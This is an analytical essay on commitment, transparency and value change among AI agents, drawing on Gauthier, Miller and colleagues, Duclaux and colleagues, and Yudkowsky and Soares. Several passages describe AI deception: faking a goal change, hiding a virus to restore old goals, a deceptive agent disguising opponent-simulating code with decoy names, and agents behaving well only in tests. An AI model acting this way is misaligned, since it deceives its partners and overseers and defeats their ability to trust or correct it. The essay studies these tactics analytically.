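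In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever is best for itself given what others do. A constrained maximizer cooperates only with those it expects to cooperate in return, but does so even when it could gain by defecting. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not perfectly.

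How translucent they need to be is easy to calculate in the running example. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers. Two of them recognize each other and cooperate with probability p, and one mistakenly cooperates with a straightforward maximizer, who exploits it, with probability q. Otherwise, both players defect. The average payoffs are

Constrained maximizer: 4rp − (1 − r)q

Straightforward maximizer: 5rq

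The constrained maximizer does better if p/q > 5/4 + (1 − r)/(4r), where p is how often constrained maximizers recognize each other, q is how often straightforward maximizers fool them, and r is the constrained share of the population. When half the population is constrained, p must be more than 1.5 times q. When only a tenth is constrained, it must be more than 3.5 times q. ALLC cooperates with everyone, so p and q are both 1 and it fails this test at any share.

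Gauthier concluded that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit disagreed. An agent deciding whether to change itself doesn't have to settle the dispute, because both accept that acquiring the disposition can be rational.

### A benevolent agent that becomes willing to retaliate

Suppose a benevolent agent plays a single round of the donation game in which its partner moves first and can read its goals. The agent gives both players' payoffs equal weight (α = 1). Helping always adds 4 to the total, so the agent will help whatever the partner does. A selfish partner sees this and defects. The partner earns 5, the agent loses 1, and the total is 4.

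Before the game, the agent could add a term to its utility function that subtracts 5 whenever it helps someone who has just defected. Helping a defector would then be worth 4 − 5 = −1 to it, so it would refuse. A selfish partner who reads the new function would earn 4 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it would cooperate. The total payoff would rise to 8, so the agent would do better by its original values, which count only the two payoffs, if it became willing to retaliate.

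| Partner | Total with original values | Total with retaliatory term |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 8 | 8 |
| Selfish, and reads the agent's goals | 4 | 8 |
| Always defects | 4 | 0 |

The change gains 4 points with each selfish reader and loses 4 with each committed defector, so it is worthwhile if selfish readers outnumber committed defectors and never misread the agent. If a selfish reader overlooks the new term, it defects, the agent refuses, and the total is 0 instead of 4. With 30% selfish readers and 10% committed defectors, the change is worthwhile only if selfish readers overlook the new term less than a third of the time.

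### Binding conduct or changing values

The agent in this example could get the same result without changing its values. It could hand its move to a simple program that copies whatever the partner did, and let the partner inspect the program. The totals would again be 8, 8 and 0. The contracts and mediators in CoopEval also bind agents' behavior in advance without changing what any agent wants.

A visible restriction can make cooperation credible even when nobody can observe preferences, as in Ao and Wu's model. To make a restriction visible, companies can publish the rules their agents operate under, and agents can identify themselves when they communicate.

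A benevolent agent should usually prefer a binding restriction on its conduct to a change in its utility function. The restriction can cover one kind of interaction and leave the agent's concern for others intact everywhere else. It can also include exceptions, such as for partners who cannot return help. A new term in the utility function may affect decisions unrelated to the original problem.

Binding conduct is not enough in three situations. One is when others care about the values themselves, as the gunman does. Miller and colleagues give a milder example, in which someone choosing an ally prefers the candidate who cares slightly more about not betraying friends, and a list of forbidden betrayals might not satisfy them.

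An agent also has a reason to change its goals when nobody can list the relevant cases in advance. An agent with its old goals will follow a rule to the letter and look for better options in cases the rule doesn't cover. An agent that wants to keep faith with its partners will do so even in situations that neither side foresaw. But writing the right values can be just as hard as writing the right rule. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI that hated giving in to blackmail would need to distinguish a blackmailer from a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays.

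The last situation arises when the agent can undo the restriction. An impartial agent is still tempted to help a partner who has already defected, and a selfish partner who expects it to switch off the program will defect. Changing the agent's values would remove its wish to undo the restriction. If it adopts a binding policy instead, something outside its control must enforce that policy, such as a platform that runs the program and prevents changes during a game.

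### Faked and partial visibility

Any agent that would gain from changing its values would gain even more from faking the change. Miller and colleagues expect others to know this and to demand evidence that is hard to fake. They also consider an AI that really changes its goals but first hides a virus near its own code to restore the old goals later. After the change, the AI would want to keep its new goals, so it would have to spend resources searching for sabotage by its earlier self.

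One of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's deceptive agents tried a simple version of this in the Coin Game. It planned a program that would simulate its opponent's next move, and told the model writing the code to hide this behind harmless names, a decoy function and a comment describing an ordinary rule. The finished program had neither the decoy nor the comment, but it did simulate the opponent, which a careful reader could have spotted.

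Duclaux and colleagues study what happens when agents see only part of one another. In their model, each program receives a belief about which program it faces, instead of that program's code. Suppose neither player picks a program at random, and both can always change what they do without changing what the other sees. They prove that the stable outcomes are then exactly those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. So if an agent's owner can make it defect with a hidden instruction, knowing only that the agent runs on a helpful model gives its partner no assurance. Testing the agent has a similar weakness, because an agent that can tell a test from a real encounter can behave well in tests and defect otherwise.

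Partial visibility can still help when it reveals something about conduct. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, greater transparency let agents sustain more cooperation in equilibrium and led replicator dynamics to select more cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether this always happens.

Being readable also has disadvantages. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and only raids the fields if it can't tell which it faces. If everyone knows that the AI can't lie, it will announce strength whenever it can, so the attacker can infer weakness from its silence. If a raid does 3 units of damage and destruction does 10, the honest AI loses 5 on average, while an AI that might be lying loses 3 because the attacker always raids. A benevolent agent protecting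 others may therefore have good reason to keep some things unreadable.

### Commitments that collide

A visible commitment works well when only one side makes it. Miller and colleagues give the example of two agents who must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to accept less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary partner, but two such agents paired with each other get nothing.

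Suppose ordinary agents split the money equally with each other and accept $20 from a committed agent. If a share y of agents are committed, they average 80(1 − y) dollars and ordinary agents average 20y + 50(1 − y). The two averages are equal at y = 60%. At that point, 36% of negotiations fail and everyone averages $32, compared with $50 if nobody had made the commitment.

The retaliatory term in the donation game is safer, because two agents that have it cooperate with each other. The danger is that a selfish partner can commit first by visibly making itself unable to cooperate. The agent's threat to refuse then has no effect, and carrying it out reduces the total from 4 to 0. Always giving in to such partners encourages more of them to commit, but never giving in sometimes leads to mutual defection.

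### Values that don't change back

The change may have been worthwhile only because of the partners the agent faced at the time. In the example above, the retaliatory term does good while selfish readers are common. If those readers later disappear and committed defectors remain, the term loses 4 points with each defector. But by then the agent's new utility function counts helping a defector as a loss, so the agent has no reason to restore its old values, although its former self would have wanted it to.

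A series of changes can do more damage than any single one. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. To trust each other, they both change their goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Both agree, because under their shared goal the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips. After two voluntary changes, the AI that wanted paperclips now wants to get rid of them.

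The first AI could have protected itself by adding a rule never to accept a change that was bad by its original goal. But allies will trust the new goals less if the old ones still control what the AI may become.

Strong competition could push this process much further. If many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, and falling slightly behind is fatal, each can gain an edge by giving up a little more of its original goals to seem a better ally or a less appealing target. Miller and colleagues argue that the survivors would then give almost all the weight in their utility functions to influencing others, unless they could agree on a limit. A benevolent agent might end up with very little benevolence, even though each change seemed to serve benevolent ends.

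### Honour as an evolutionary accident

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against expecting capable AIs to learn to keep promises when nothing forces them to, as people often do. Keeping promises helps people who will deal with each other again, but the benefits of a good reputation come late and are hard for natural selection to act on. In their view, a general distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve, and it sometimes makes humans keep promises that don't benefit them. They see no reason why AI training would produce the same shortcut.

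They add that honour is unreliable even in humans. European colonists, for example, broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. An AI that becomes far more powerful than its partners would be in the colonists' position, because no one could later punish it for breaking an agreement.

This argument is about AIs that are indifferent to people. A benevolent AI has another reason to keep its promises, since breaking them usually hurts someone. But the stranded driver case shows that this reason can fail, so even a benevolent AI may need a separate commitment to keeping its word. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, we can't expect that commitment to develop by itself, and someone would have to build it in.

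They think two superintelligent AIs might manage this, because each could read the other's mind well enough to do what FairBot does. Humans can't read an AI's mind that well, so when an AI announces a binding commitment, they can't tell whether the commitment will survive as the AI becomes more capable, whether the AI is lying, or whether it is mistaken about its future self. They compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who can't tell good cars from bad should buy only if more than 80% of the cars on offer work, and sellers who notice the buyer's ignorance will offer broken ones.

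Their argument also counts against trusting AIs unconditionally. An AI has a reason to become trustworthy only if people would have refused to release an untrustworthy one. If people would have released it whether or not it was trustworthy, its promise had no effect on its release, and it gains nothing by keeping that promise.
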